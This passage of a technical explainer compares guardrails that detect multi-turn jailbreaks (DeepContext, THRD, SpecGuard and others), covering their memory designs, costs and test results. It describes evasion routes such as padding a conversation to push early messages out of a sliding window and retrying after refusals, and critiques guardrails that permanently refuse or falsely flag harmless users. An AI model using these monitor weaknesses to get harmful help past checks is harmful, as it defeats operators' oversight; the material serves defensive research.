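| Current message, any-turn rule | 77.23% | 51.22% (168 of 328) | 6.34% (36 of 568) |
| User history so far, any-turn rule | 89.29% | 21.95% (72 of 328) | 4.23% (24 of 568) |
| Complete single prompt | 89.73% | 10.98% (36 of 328) | 9.86% (56 of 568) |

When given the conversation history, JDPI missed 12 fewer attacks and wrongly flagged 96 fewer harmless conversations, so most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. A likely reason is that Qiu and Li tuned the detector on complete prompts. A single message from the middle of a conversation is a fragment unlike those prompts, while the accumulated history increasingly resembles one. If so, the experiment shows that reassembling a scattered request helps, but not necessarily that recognising escalation does.

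With the history included, JDPI wrongly flagged 72 of the 160 "semi-benign" conversations, which use alarming vocabulary for a harmless purpose. The history reduced the false alarm rate for this group from 75% to 45%. Among the 168 conversations with no alarming vocabulary, false alarms fell from 28.57% to none. The novelist's conversation belongs in the semi-benign group, so JDPI could still flag it even with her earlier messages in view.

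The history didn't consistently reduce missed attacks. Qiu and Li repeated the replay at six stages of the encoder's training. At the first stage, where the threshold was 0.25, JDPI flagged every conversation with or without the history. At each of the other five, the history raised accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points and lowered the false-positive rate, but it increased missed attacks at two of those stages and reduced them at three. The published result comes from the final stage, which was also the best.

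Moving from the single prompt to the any-turn rule with history roughly halved the missed attacks and doubled the false alarms, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. The two inputs are also worded differently, so the any-turn rule may not account for the whole shift. With the same threshold, a conventional classifier built on the same encoder wrongly flagged 10.67% of the harmless examples when they were single prompts and 100% of them in the replay. But at an earlier training stage, it reached 87.61% with the history and beat JDPI, so it isn't settled which method is better.

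Testing any detector by replay is also limited because the user's messages were fixed in advance, so nobody rephrased a request after a block or changed course when the model became cautious. The any-turn rule also gives a detector full credit even if it raises an alarm only at the last message. The result may not carry over to other kinds of attack. Qiu and Li took versions of JDPI adapted to three other datasets and tested them on these single prompts. Accuracy was between 70% and 77%, while a detector that labeled every prompt harmful would have scored 63%.

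### The cost of rereading

A guardrail that checks the full history at every turn reads the first turn once, then the first two, then the first three. If each turn has k tokens, the total after n turns is

k(1 + 2 + ... + n) = k n(n + 1)/2

Over 50 turns of 200 tokens each, a guardrail that rereads the whole conversation at every turn processes 200 × 50 × 51 / 2 = 255,000 tokens. That is 25.5 times the 10,000 tokens it would process by reading each turn once. For n turns the ratio is (n + 1)/2, so doubling the number of turns roughly doubles the ratio and quadruples the total.

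A sliding window stops this growth. With a ten-turn window, the guardrail reads 55 turns' worth of text over the first ten checks and ten turns at each of the remaining 40, for a total of 455 turns, or 91,000 tokens.

Caching is the other way to save money. When a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its stored calculations for that text and process only the rest. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text on its recent models and, on most of them, a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. The shared opening must be at least 1,024 tokens long, and by default the discount lasts for at least 30 minutes after the last use.

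In the 50-turn example, the first five checks are too short to cache, so their 3,000 tokens are billed at the normal price. The sixth check caches all 1,200 tokens it reads, which costs as much as 1,500 tokens at the normal price. Each of the other 44 checks caches 200 new tokens and reuses the rest. Together, those 44 checks add the equivalent of 11,000 tokens for storage and 24,200 for reuse. The total cost is equivalent to 39,700 tokens, about 84% less than the 255,000 without caching.

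OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Luna's price as $0.10 per million input tokens, so costs can be compared in dollars. The figures exclude the policy text and the judge's output.

| Method, for 50 turns of 200 tokens | Equivalent tokens at full price | Cost per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Read each turn once | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| Reread a ten-turn window | 91,000 | $9,100 |
| Reread the full history | 255,000 | $25,500 |
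| Reread the full history with caching | 39,700 | $3,970 |

Rereading the whole conversation with caching costs less than half as much as rereading a ten-turn window without caching. Caching helps the window very little, because once the window is full, dropping the oldest turn changes the start of the transcript and the stored calculations no longer match. A developer who chose a short window only to save money may therefore be losing the early turns without saving any.

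The saving depends on how the developer lays out the text. OpenAI's recent models check for stored openings that end where a message ends or where the developer has placed a marker. A guardrail that puts the whole transcript in one growing message, without markers, would probably get little discount, because the end of that message changes every time. Adding each turn as a new message avoids the problem. Accuracy can also fall as a transcript gets longer, and caching doesn't prevent that.

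## How can a guardrail keep a running record of risk?

A stateful guardrail can avoid rereading the transcript by updating its summary with each new message and judging the two together. The running score in the explosives example is a very simple summary. But a single number can't record what the suspicion was about, and it fades at the same rate whether the next message is a thank-you or a request for practical detail.

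DeepContext (Albrethsen et al., February 2026) replaces that number with a long list of numbers and learns from examples how to update the list.

### How DeepContext updates its memory

At each turn, a small language model called BERT reads the user's message. A weighting step gives more influence to the words most useful for spotting attacks. The result is an embedding e_t, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the message.

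The memory h_t is a list of 2,048 numbers. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of neural network for processing sequences, computes it from e_t and the previous memory h_(t-1):

z_t = σ(W_z e_t + U_z h_(t-1) + b_z)

q_t = σ(W_q e_t + U_q h_(t-1) + b_q)

h̃_t = tanh(W e_t + U(q_t ⊙ h_(t-1)) + b)

h_t = (1 - z_t) ⊙ h_(t-1) + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

The network learns the values in every W, U and b during training. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The function σ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps each entry to a value between -1 and 1.

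The list h̃_t is the proposed new memory. The update gate z_t sets how much of it the GRU uses, separately for each entry. Where z_t is 0, the GRU keeps the old value, and where it is 1, the GRU replaces the old value completely. The reset gate q_t is applied earlier and sets how much of the old memory goes into h̃_t. When an entry of q_t is close to 0, the GRU leaves out most of that part of the old memory when it computes h̃_t, which is useful if the user has changed the subject.

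If z_t were always 0.2, the last equation would become h_t = 0.8h_(t-1) + 0.2h̃_t, and old turns would fade at the same rate as in the simple running score. But a GRU can keep the gate z_t close to 0 during small talk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one entry of the memory is 0.60 and twenty harmless messages follow, each with a proposal of 0. The entry falls to 0.007 with a fixed gate of 0.2, but only to 0.40 with a gate of 0.02. So if the GRU has learned to recognise padding, an attacker can't necessarily use it to erase an early message, as they could with a sliding window.

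The GRU could also help with the first user's vague fifth message, which only asks for more detail. If the novelist sends the same message, e_t is the same, but her earlier turns produce a different h_(t-1). Both gates and the proposal use h_(t-1), so the two users' messages can receive different scores.

To get that score, DeepContext gives a classifier the combined list

R_t = [φ(h_t); e_t]

where φ is a learned step that expands the memory into a longer list and the semicolon attaches the current embedding to the end. The classifier turns R_t into a probability that the conversation is an attack.

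The classifier receives e_t directly, even though the current message has already influenced h_t, because the memory can smooth out a sudden change. If the update gate is nearly shut, even a blatant request barely alters h_t, but the direct copy lets the classifier react immediately. Albrethsen and colleagues checked this with JailbreakBench, which consists of single messages with no history to use. DeepContext caught every harmful request, with a precision of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.98.

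The GRU has three layers, each with its own memory, so DeepContext carries 6,144 numbers from turn to turn however long the conversation gets, or about 12 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that companies could use these numbers as a compact audit trail instead of reviewing full logs. But a reviewer can't tell from the numbers why something was blocked, so an operator who has to justify a block would still need the text. The researchers also propose combining the GRU with explicit rules, which people can check.

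### DeepContext against other guardrails

Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. The test used 35 jailbreaks from each of six collections and 200 harmless conversations from each of four. The table compares DeepContext with the main alternatives. "Turns to detection" is the average turn at which a guardrail identified an attack.

| Guardrail | F1 | Recall | Precision | Turns to detection | Time per turn |
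|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 4.24 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.83 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 5.03 | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 5.73 | 317 ms |
| Google Model Armor | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 4.56 | 81 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 3.12 | 64 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 6.09 | 43 ms |
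| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 8.00 | 77 ms |

DeepContext's lead is large, but it's unclear how much of it comes from the memory. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a tiny classifier that looks for known attack patterns, has no memory, yet it caught 60% of the jailbreaks. Many of them must therefore contain wording that is suspicious without a record of the whole conversation. DeepContext also benefited from training on hundreds of thousands of conversations chosen for this task. Albrethsen and colleagues didn't test a version without the GRU, which would have separated the effect of the memory from that of the training data.

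DeepContext's developers have a commercial interest in its results, since they present it as the foundation of a broader security pipeline. They also keep the full training set proprietary.

HH-RLHF, XGuard and the DEF CON red-teaming data supplied conversations for both training and testing. Together they account for 70 of the 210 jailbreaks and 200 of the 800 harmless conversations in the test set. The team kept the test conversations themselves out of training, but conversations from the same collection often share a format or an attack generator, so DeepContext may do worse on attacks from other sources.

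Conversation length may also have helped the detector. The median jailbreak had seven turns and the median harmless conversation had four, so a detector that became a little more suspicious with every turn would have gained some accuracy from length alone. The harmless conversations came from general chat, instruction-following, function-calling (where a model operates other software) and ordinary assistance. Few of them are likely to resemble the novelist's conversation, so the 3.5% false-positive rate is weak evidence of how often the detector would wrongly flag people like her.

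The average number of turns to detection can mislead because it depends on which attacks a guardrail catches. If guardrail A catches only 100 easy attacks, all at turn 3, and guardrail B catches the same 100 at turn 3 and 100 harder ones at turn 7, A's average is 3 turns and B's is 5. B looks slower even though it was just as fast on the easy attacks and caught twice as many overall. Albrethsen and colleagues explain Qwen3Guard's low average this way, but the same problem also weakens the other comparisons in that column. A fair comparison would use only the attacks that both guardrails caught.

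The DeepContext paper also argues that its system can raise the alarm before the attacker explicitly asks for harmful content. Its average of 4.24 turns to detection doesn't establish that, because some attackers may have obtained what they wanted by turn 3. Testing the claim would require labeling the turn where each attack became harmful.

The paper lists Granite Guardian's time as 125 ms per turn in its results table but as 1,430 ms in its discussion, where it concludes that this is too slow for live chat. That conclusion is much less convincing at 125 ms. The times for cloud services include network delay, so they aren't a clean comparison of the guardrails' own speed either. DeepContext does seem to need little computing power. It took 19 ms even on a modest graphics processor, and 474 ms on a free machine without one.

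### Does harmless text hide the attack?

Albrethsen and colleagues also tested four language models on the full transcripts and on only the last five turns of each conversation. None of the models scored better with the full transcripts, so more history does not always help.

| Judge | F1, full transcript | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
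| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Their explanation is signal dilution, in which the few revealing sentences become harder for the judge to pick out as harmless text accumulates. They argue that a GRU avoids the problem because its gates can discard irrelevant turns.

Dilution is plausible, but these scores don't establish it. If dilution were the cause, the judges would miss more attacks, which would lower recall. But F1 also falls when false alarms increase, and Albrethsen and colleagues publish only F1 for the full transcripts. Dilution is also harder to reconcile with the conversation lengths, because a five-turn window removes only two turns from the median jailbreak and none from the median harmless conversation. A few very long attacks (the longest had 49 turns) may have caused most of Llama Guard 4's drop, but there is no breakdown by length to confirm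 it.

Mishra and colleagues found that some guard models can do very well on full transcripts. A much smaller version of Qwen3Guard had a ROC AUC of 0.992 on their artificial eight-turn conversations and 0.997 on a set of human-written attacks with three user messages each. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 on the eight-turn set but only 0.695 on the shorter one, so the style of the attacks evidently mattered more than their length.

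Those results don't refute dilution, since eight turns may be too few for it to have much effect. A guardrail with a high ROC AUC can also perform badly at its default threshold. One of the Qwen3Guard figures must be wrong. For the human-written attacks, Mishra and colleagues list a ROC AUC of 0.997 but a false-positive rate of 100% at a threshold that catches 90% of the attacks. With that ROC AUC, the rate could be about 6% at most.

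An operator therefore shouldn't assume that sending the whole transcript is safer. It would be sensible to test the chosen model with and without the whole transcript, on conversations as long as the ones it will handle.

### Keeping an entry for every message

A GRU compresses the whole conversation into a fixed-size memory, and it cannot recover a detail once a gate discards it. Hu, Salih and colleagues at Zscaler, a security company, avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each message. They released the design in June 2026 in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*.

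An encoder reads up to 256 tokens of each message separately and produces one embedding that summarizes the message and one for each token. A second network then compares the summaries to find patterns across messages, such as a return to a topic the model had refused to discuss. When a summary is too coarse, the network can also use the token embeddings from any message. It does both using attention, which gives each embedding a weight and combines the embeddings according to those weights.

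The saving comes from encoding messages separately. Attention over a whole transcript compares every token with every other one. For 24 messages of 256 tokens, that is

(24 × 256)² = 6,144² ≈ 37.7 million comparisons per layer

Encoding the 24 messages one at a time takes 24 × 256² ≈ 1.6 million, or one twenty-fourth as many. The second network adds about 154,000 per layer. If a live service saved the embeddings, it would need to encode only the new messages at each turn.

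In exchange, the record is much larger. A full set of token embeddings for 24 messages contains 24 × 256 × 768 ≈ 4.7 million numbers, roughly 770 times what DeepContext carries. The detector also keeps only the latest 24 messages, or 12 turns, so the novelist's explanation at turn 2 would be gone by turn 14 at the latest.

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 95.9%, for an F1 of 0.9394, and wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general model they compared it with, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%.

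Their comparison of different versions is more informative than the comparison with Claude, because the training data and the message encoder stayed the same:

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.06% | 2.82% |
| Compares summaries only | 90.76% | 5.08% |
| Looks back at words only | 78.30% | 2.96% |
| Plain average of the summaries | 75.56% | 4.62% |

The DeepContext test lacked this control. Comparing summaries accounts for most of the extra attacks caught, while access to individual words mainly prevents false alarms. Both detectors that compare summaries do far better than a plain average, which is good evidence that the method for combining turns matters, but weaker evidence that these detectors recognise escalation. In 729 of the test attacks, a single hostile message appears late in an otherwise harmless conversation, and a detector can catch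 these by picking out that message, which an average would dilute.

In jailbreaks, the detector gave late user messages up to 16 times the attention weight it gave them in harmless conversations. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to detect escalation. But the training data also included attacks with a hostile message inserted at a late position, so the detector may have learned where such messages usually appear.

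There are other reasons to expect lower scores in practice. Of the 5,856 test attacks, 3,211 are generated conversations. Hu and colleagues removed exact and partial duplicates of the training data and describe the test as out-of-distribution, but UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2 supplied harmless conversations to both the training and test sets. The test does include more than 1,200 generated harmless conversations that look like attacks or discuss security, but Hu and colleagues don't report a separate false-positive rate for them.

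The detector also judged each conversation only once, at the end. Hu and colleagues defined a score for every turn but didn't test it, and they didn't measure running time. A live guardrail that checked every turn would have more chances to raise a false alarm, so its false alarm rate may be higher than 2.8%.

### THRD's score from four modules

DeepContext and the hierarchical detector both need large sets of labelled conversations. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that needs no training. The guardrail prompts a language model to answer three questions and combines the answers with a formula.

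- The turn-level risk assessor gives the current message a risk score R from 1 to 5.
- The historical context analyser reads the conversation and labels its direction safe or unsafe.
- The response evaluator judges whether the model's reply may help someone cause harm. It runs only in some situations, and only after the user has received the reply, so its verdict affects the next turn.
- The decision module calculates a final score and chooses how to respond.

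Let J_h and J_r be the previous turn's verdicts on the history and on the reply. A bad verdict counts as a fixed number γ and a good one as 0. The decision module calculates

F = R + Λ(R) × Ω

Λ(R) = 1 - (R - 1)/4

Ω = √(αJ_h² + βJ_r²)

where α and β set the importance of each verdict. Λ is 1 when R is 1 and falls to 0 when R is 5, so the history counts most when the current message looks harmless. Since Λ(R) is the same as (5 - R)/4, the formula can also be written as

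F = R + (5 - R) × Ω/4

Bad verdicts move the score part of the way from R towards the maximum of 5. An Ω of 2 moves it halfway, so if the first user's vague fifth message got an R of only 1, its final score would be 3.

If the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns, the decision module adds a fixed penalty. The protected model then answers normally if the score is 2.0 or below, answers under extra safety constraints if it is above 2.0 but no higher than 3.5, and refuses if it is above 3.5. After one refusal, THRD refuses every later message in the conversation without checking it.

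When both earlier verdicts are good, F equals R, so a single message rated 4 ends the conversation permanently. Ma and colleagues say that most false alarms occur because individual words raise this first rating, such as "kill" in a computing question about stopping a process. The novelist, who has to write about an explosion, would constantly risk a false alarm.

They tested THRD on two small open models from 2024, so the attack success rates without it are mainly of historical interest. With X-Teaming, an automated attack in which several AI agents plan together, the rate on HarmBench tasks fell from 100% to 4.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% for Llama 3 8B. Removing one part of THRD at a time, on the Llama model, gave these results:

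| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full THRD | 1.59% |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.15% |
| Without the response evaluator | 17.07% |
| Without the turn-level assessor | 25.37% |
| Without the history analyser | 26.07% |
| Without the history analyser or response evaluator | 33.30% |

The history clearly helps, but its order may not matter much. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the earlier turns before the analyser read them, the success rate of another automated attack rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. They regard this as confirmation that the analyser uses the sequence, but the change is so small that nearly all the benefit seems to come from the content of the earlier turns. Stopping these attacks also didn't require a long memory, since THRD first refused most of them at turn 2.

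Permanent refusal lowered the attack success rate by about 3.6 percentage points, but its effect on legitimate users is unknown. Ma and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals with XSTest, a set of single harmless prompts. THRD raised the refusal rate on it by 2.8 points for each model, to 12.4% and 18.8%. Because a single prompt has no later turns, the test can't measure how many harmless conversations permanent refusal would end early.

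THRD is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per turn with one model and 22 with the other on a single graphics card, mostly because the history analyser rereads the whole conversation. THRD's running record contains only a few verdicts and scores, which don't replace the transcript.

### Tracking drift, disclosures and refusals

Mishra and colleagues' framework for conversational risk accumulation tracks three quantities that a person could inspect, unlike the numbers in DeepContext's memory, which have no individual meaning.

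Semantic drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its starting purpose. If e_0 is an embedding of that purpose and e_t an embedding of a summary of the conversation so far, then

S_1 = 1 - cos(e_0, e_t)

where the cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. S_1 is therefore 0 if the topic hasn't changed.

The second quantity, S_2, measures accumulated disclosures. A program extracts people, organisations and places from the model's replies, along with items such as account numbers, and records what the model has revealed about each. For entity k, let w_k be the total sensitivity of those details, w_k,max the highest possible total and a_k the share of its listed attributes that the model has revealed. In their illustrations,

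S_2 = Σ w_k a_k² / Σ w_k,max

Squaring a_k makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than scattered facts. If a person has six listed attributes, revealing three gives a_k² = 0.25, while revealing all six gives 1.

The third quantity, S_3, measures how quickly the model's refusal rate is falling. It is the downward slope of that rate over a recent window of replies, six by default. If the model refuses three times and then complies three times, a straight line fitted to the six replies falls by about 0.26 per turn, so S_3 is about 0.26.

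After rescaling S_1 and S_3 to lie between 0 and 1, Mishra and colleagues add the three with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20.

These definitions fit the explosives example badly. The disclosure record covers names, places and credentials, so an explanation of how explosives work would add almost nothing to S_2. The model answers the first user four times before refusing at turn 5, so its refusal rate rises and S_3 is -0.2 over those five replies. The correct refusal therefore makes the conversation look safer on this measure. The reference software also detects refusals by keyword, and its labels matched Llama Guard 3's on only 11.5% of 200 turns.

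The weighted sum performed poorly in tests. Mishra and colleagues built 1,200 artificial conversations, with attacks and harmless versions on matching topics. All were eight turns long, so length could not help detection as it may have for DeepContext. On the 240 conversations reserved for testing, the sum had a ROC AUC of 0.598, not much better than guessing. A threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks flagged two thirds of the harmless conversations.

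They then fed the three quantities and five other measurements from each turn into a small GRU called CRA-Net. Its ROC AUC was 0.993, but much of that came from memorising the templates behind the artificial conversations. When GPT-4o mini reworded the templates, the score dropped to 0.829. A variant trained to ignore the differences between types of attack scored 0.919 on both the original and reworded versions.

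That variant still had trouble with types of attack that weren't in its training data. When Mishra and colleagues trained it on four types of attack and tested it on splitting attacks, its ROC AUC was 0.259, which means it usually scored harmless conversations as more dangerous than attacks. Its ROC AUC was 0.929 on human-written attacks of a type closer to its training data.

They describe one result as ready for deployment. With a threshold of 0.492, the variant caught every attack in the artificial test and flagged none of 1,000 real chats from ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. But they had chosen that threshold using the same 1,000 chats, and at 0.476 the variant flagged all of them. A difference of 0.016 therefore separates a perfect filter from a useless one. They also list a recall of 90% at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one, which is impossible on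 the same attacks. (The 90% may be the target they set during tuning.)

An inspectable record is still appealing because a reviewer could see whether a change of topic or the model's own disclosures triggered an alarm. But the evidence so far suggests that these three quantities are too crude to be the only basis for the decision.

*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents G-Guard, which stores the conversation as a graph. Each user message is a point connected to the people, objects and ideas it mentions, so a vague question can be linked to something the user named several turns earlier. G-Guard also finds the most similar question in a labelled database and adds it to the graph. When the graph grows too large, G-Guard keeps the parts connected to the most relevant messages. Huang and colleagues report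 that G-Guard beat every baseline on every measure. But their database and tests both draw on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and if the database contains the original of a test question, the match may reveal the correct label.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it stores | Cost per turn | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext (Albrethsen and colleagues) | 6,144 numbers | 19 ms on a graphics processor | 210 jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations |
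| Hierarchical detector (Hu and colleagues) | Summary and token embeddings for up to 24 messages | No published timing | 5,856 jailbreaks and 8,182 harmless conversations |
| THRD (Ma and colleagues) | The transcript, recent verdicts and scores, and whether it has refused | About 15 to 22 s | Two automated multi-turn attacks on two small models, plus single harmless prompts |
| Conversational risk accumulation (Mishra and colleagues) | Starting purpose, disclosures and recent refusals | 73 ms at 8 turns and 1,743 ms at 128, on an ordinary processor | 1,200 artificial conversations, later reworded and extended, and 972 conversations written by people |
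| G-Guard (Huang and colleagues) | A graph of messages and the things they mention | Entity extraction, a database search and a pass through a graph network | 1,515 multi-turn questions built from two public sets, plus others generated with GPT-4o |

Among the results described here, only DeepContext (0.84) and the hierarchical detector (0.94) have a published F1 for multi-turn jailbreaks. These scores don't show that the hierarchical detector is better. F1 includes precision, so it depends partly on the share of attacks in the test, which was 21% for DeepContext and 42% for the hierarchical detector. With the same recall and false-positive rate, DeepContext's F1 would rise to about 0.88 on a test with 42% attacks.

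The two tests also used different conversations. Red Queen, a collection of short automated attacks, supplied 35 jailbreaks to DeepContext's test and 802 to the hierarchical detector's, and neither team published separate results for it. Most of the remaining attacks in each test have no counterpart in the other. The hierarchical detector also judged each conversation once, after it ended, while DeepContext's test recorded the turn at which DeepContext caught an attack. A fair ranking would require both detectors to judge the same new conversations turn by turn, with thresholds set to produce the same false-positive rate.

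## Can forbidden conversation patterns be written as explicit rules?

SpecGuard, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, defines the conversations it forbids in ten written rules. DeepContext and the other guardrails that keep a running record have no such written definition. SpecGuard converts each turn into a short list of facts and raises an alarm when the facts match any of the rules. It has no learned parameters and reads only the transcript, so an operator can use it with any chatbot.

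### From language to facts

SpecGuard's facts are propositions, statements that are either true or false of a particular turn. There are 15 of them:

- Six describe the user's message, such as whether the user is pursuing a harmful objective, asking for steps to carry it out or asking the model to continue an earlier answer.
- Seven describe the reply, such as whether it has substantive content, gives procedural detail, names a specific method or effectively refuses.
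- Two describe the history: whether the conversation currently concerns a harmful objective, and whether an earlier turn established an objective that the user returns to.

Li and colleagues exclude propositions that mean "attack" or "unsafe reply", because a rule built on such a proposition would only reproduce the output of whatever classifier supplied the proposition.

The facts come from 52 fixed text matchers, which search Chinese and English text for features such as harmful topics, numbered steps, quantities and refusals. Six more matchers connect these facts, for example by linking an earlier objective to a later request to continue when both are in the same risk category. SpecGuard also saves the words that support each fact.

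### How a rule follows a conversation

The rules use linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) traces the logic to Pnueli's work in 1977 and its version for finite sequences to De Giacomo and Vardi in 2013. SpecGuard needs only two operators besides "and", "or" and "not". In a conversation with n turns so far:

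- X q is true at turn i if i < n and q is true at turn i + 1.
- F q is true at turn i if q is true at some turn from i to n.

X therefore means "at the next turn" and F means "at some turn". With ∧ for "and", the formula

F(p ∧ X q)

is true of a conversation if p holds at some turn and q holds at the very next one.

In the explosives example, the model refuses the first user's request for practical detail at turn 5. Suppose it refuses again at turn 6 and gives detailed help at turn 7. Let p mean "the model refuses" and q mean "the user returns to the request and gets detailed help". SpecGuard compiles the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that changes state as it reads each turn.

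| Turn | What happens | True facts | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The model explains how people handled mining explosives | Neither | Searching |
| 5 | The user asks for practical detail and the model refuses | p | Waiting |
| 6 | The user gives a new reason and the model refuses again | p | Waiting |
| 7 | The user tries again and the model gives detailed help | q | Alarm |

If q is true in the waiting state, the automaton moves to the alarm state. If q is false but p is true again, it keeps waiting, with the newer turn as the possible start of a match. If both are false, it goes back to searching. The alarm state is permanent because later messages can't undo a match.

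The automaton depends on the order of events. If the same four turns happened in reverse, the help would come before the refusals and the automaton would never reach the alarm state. The running score in the explosives example, however, raised its alarm even earlier when the scores were reversed.

The formula connects only neighbouring turns. If an unrelated question came between the last refusal and the successful request, the automaton would return to searching and this rule would miss the attack. F(p ∧ F q) would connect turns at any distance, but a similar rule about harmful objectives could link a harmful objective at turn 2 to unrelated help at turn 40. Li and colleagues instead use the two history propositions to connect turns that are further apart.

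### Why a request alone can't break a rule

Several rules share a condition that can be called detailed help:

Q = S ∧ (P ∨ M ∨ E ∨ T) ∧ ¬R

The reply must have substantive content (S) and at least one of procedural detail (P), a specific method (M), something that enables action (E), or harmful content tailored to a target (T). It must not be an effective refusal (R). The symbols ∨ and ¬ mean "or" and "not".

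| Rule | Previous turn | Current turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | User pursues a harmful objective and asks how to carry it out; reply gives procedural detail |
| 2 | – | Conversation concerns a harmful objective; reply names a specific method |
| 3 | – | User pursues a harmful objective and asks how to carry it out; reply enables action or gives targeted content |
| 4 | – | User pursues a harmful objective with an evasion tactic; reply gives detailed help |
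| 5 | User pursues a harmful objective | User asks to continue and gets detailed help |
| 6 | User pursues a harmful objective | User escalates and gets detailed help |
| 7 | Model refuses | User continues or refers back and gets detailed help |
| 8 | Model helps partially | User continues or escalates and gets detailed help |
| 9 | An earlier objective is on record | User returns to it and gets detailed help |
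| 10 | Detailed help in a harmful context | Detailed help in a harmful context again |

A conversation can violate a rule only if the model gives substantive help, so a user can't trigger an alarm just by asking. This protects the novelist, who doesn't ask for practical help. A mistaken refusal also can't count as a violation by itself.

The disadvantage is that SpecGuard can't raise an alarm until the model has written something that looks like harmful help. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned detector that accumulates evidence from the model's internal activations and simulates how the conversation might continue. On three benchmarks, the detector raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%.

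If SpecGuard checks each reply before the user sees it, it can still stop the reply that triggers the alarm. But rule 10 triggers only on the second detailed reply in a row, so the user will already have seen the first unless another rule caught it.

### Live checks and later audits

In runtime mode, SpecGuard extracts facts from the user's message. It then holds the model's reply in a private buffer while it extracts facts from the reply and advances a temporary copy of each automaton. If no copy reaches the alarm state, SpecGuard saves the new states and releases the reply. Otherwise, it withholds the reply and, depending on the operator's policy, blocks it, replaces it or sends it to a human reviewer.

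SpecGuard leaves its saved record unchanged when it withholds a reply, so one alarm doesn't permanently end the conversation, unlike a refusal in THRD. But the record also omits the failed attempt, presumably unless the operator adds a replacement refusal to the transcript.

In audit mode, SpecGuard replays a finished conversation in order and records the first turn at which each rule matched. Both modes use the same automata, and later messages can't change the facts from earlier turns, so both should reach the same verdict on the same text. Li and colleagues processed 17,913 turns in 246.8 seconds on an Apple M4 processor, or about 14 milliseconds per turn with four conversations running in parallel.

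### What a reviewer can check

For each alarm, SpecGuard produces a record that Li and colleagues call a witness. It contains the rule that matched, the turns involved, the facts that were true at each turn, and the words that supported them. It also has short codes that identify the exact version of the rule and the list of facts, so a reviewer can detect later changes to either.

From a risk score of 0.84, a reviewer can learn how confident a detector was, but not what to look for in the transcript. If SpecGuard flagged the novelist, a reviewer could see, for example, that a matcher had labeled a character's plan as the user's own objective. The reviewer could then correct the matcher and replay the conversation to check whether SpecGuard still flagged it.

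In a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, also titled *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) use "warrant" for evidence, separate from a verdict, of what a system guarantees and on what grounds. By that standard, SpecGuard's witness guarantees that a rule matched the extracted facts, but not that the facts were true. SpecGuard produces no witness when it misses an attack, so the audit trail can help reviewers investigate false alarms much more than missed attacks.

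Li and colleagues tested the witnesses by generating 5,000 random sequences of facts. The rules matched 995 of the sequences, and each of the 1,652 resulting witnesses reproduced the original verdict when replayed. This is good evidence that the software keeps accurate records, but the test used random facts, so it doesn't show whether the matchers interpret language correctly.

Their claim that nobody had previously applied this kind of live rule checking to a model's conversations seems wrong. Kekatos and colleagues cite TemporalGuard, an earlier 2026 system by Cohen and colleagues that checks conversations against temporal-logic rules about past events. SpecGuard may still be the first set of such rules written specifically for multi-turn jailbreaks.

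### Detection and false alarms

Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on 10,075 conversations and compared it with four open guard models released in 2024 and 2025. SafeDialBench has Chinese and English sets, and a conversation in either counts as an attack if a reply from the model broke the safety rules. SafeMTData contains attacks from an automated method called ActorAttack, including some where the model refuses in its final reply. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

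| Guardrail | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 98.4% / 2.8% | 96.9% / 10.7% | 90.7% / 3.6% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 62.7% / 3.0% | 47.5% / 1.8% | 58.3% / 6.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 29.2% / 1.2% | 48.8% / 0.9% | 53.9% / 2.2% |
| BingoGuard-8B | 22.4% / 1.2% | 15.9% / 1.8% | 5.6% / 7.6% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 8.7% / 0.7% | 9.5% / 0.2% | 13.5% / 1.7% |

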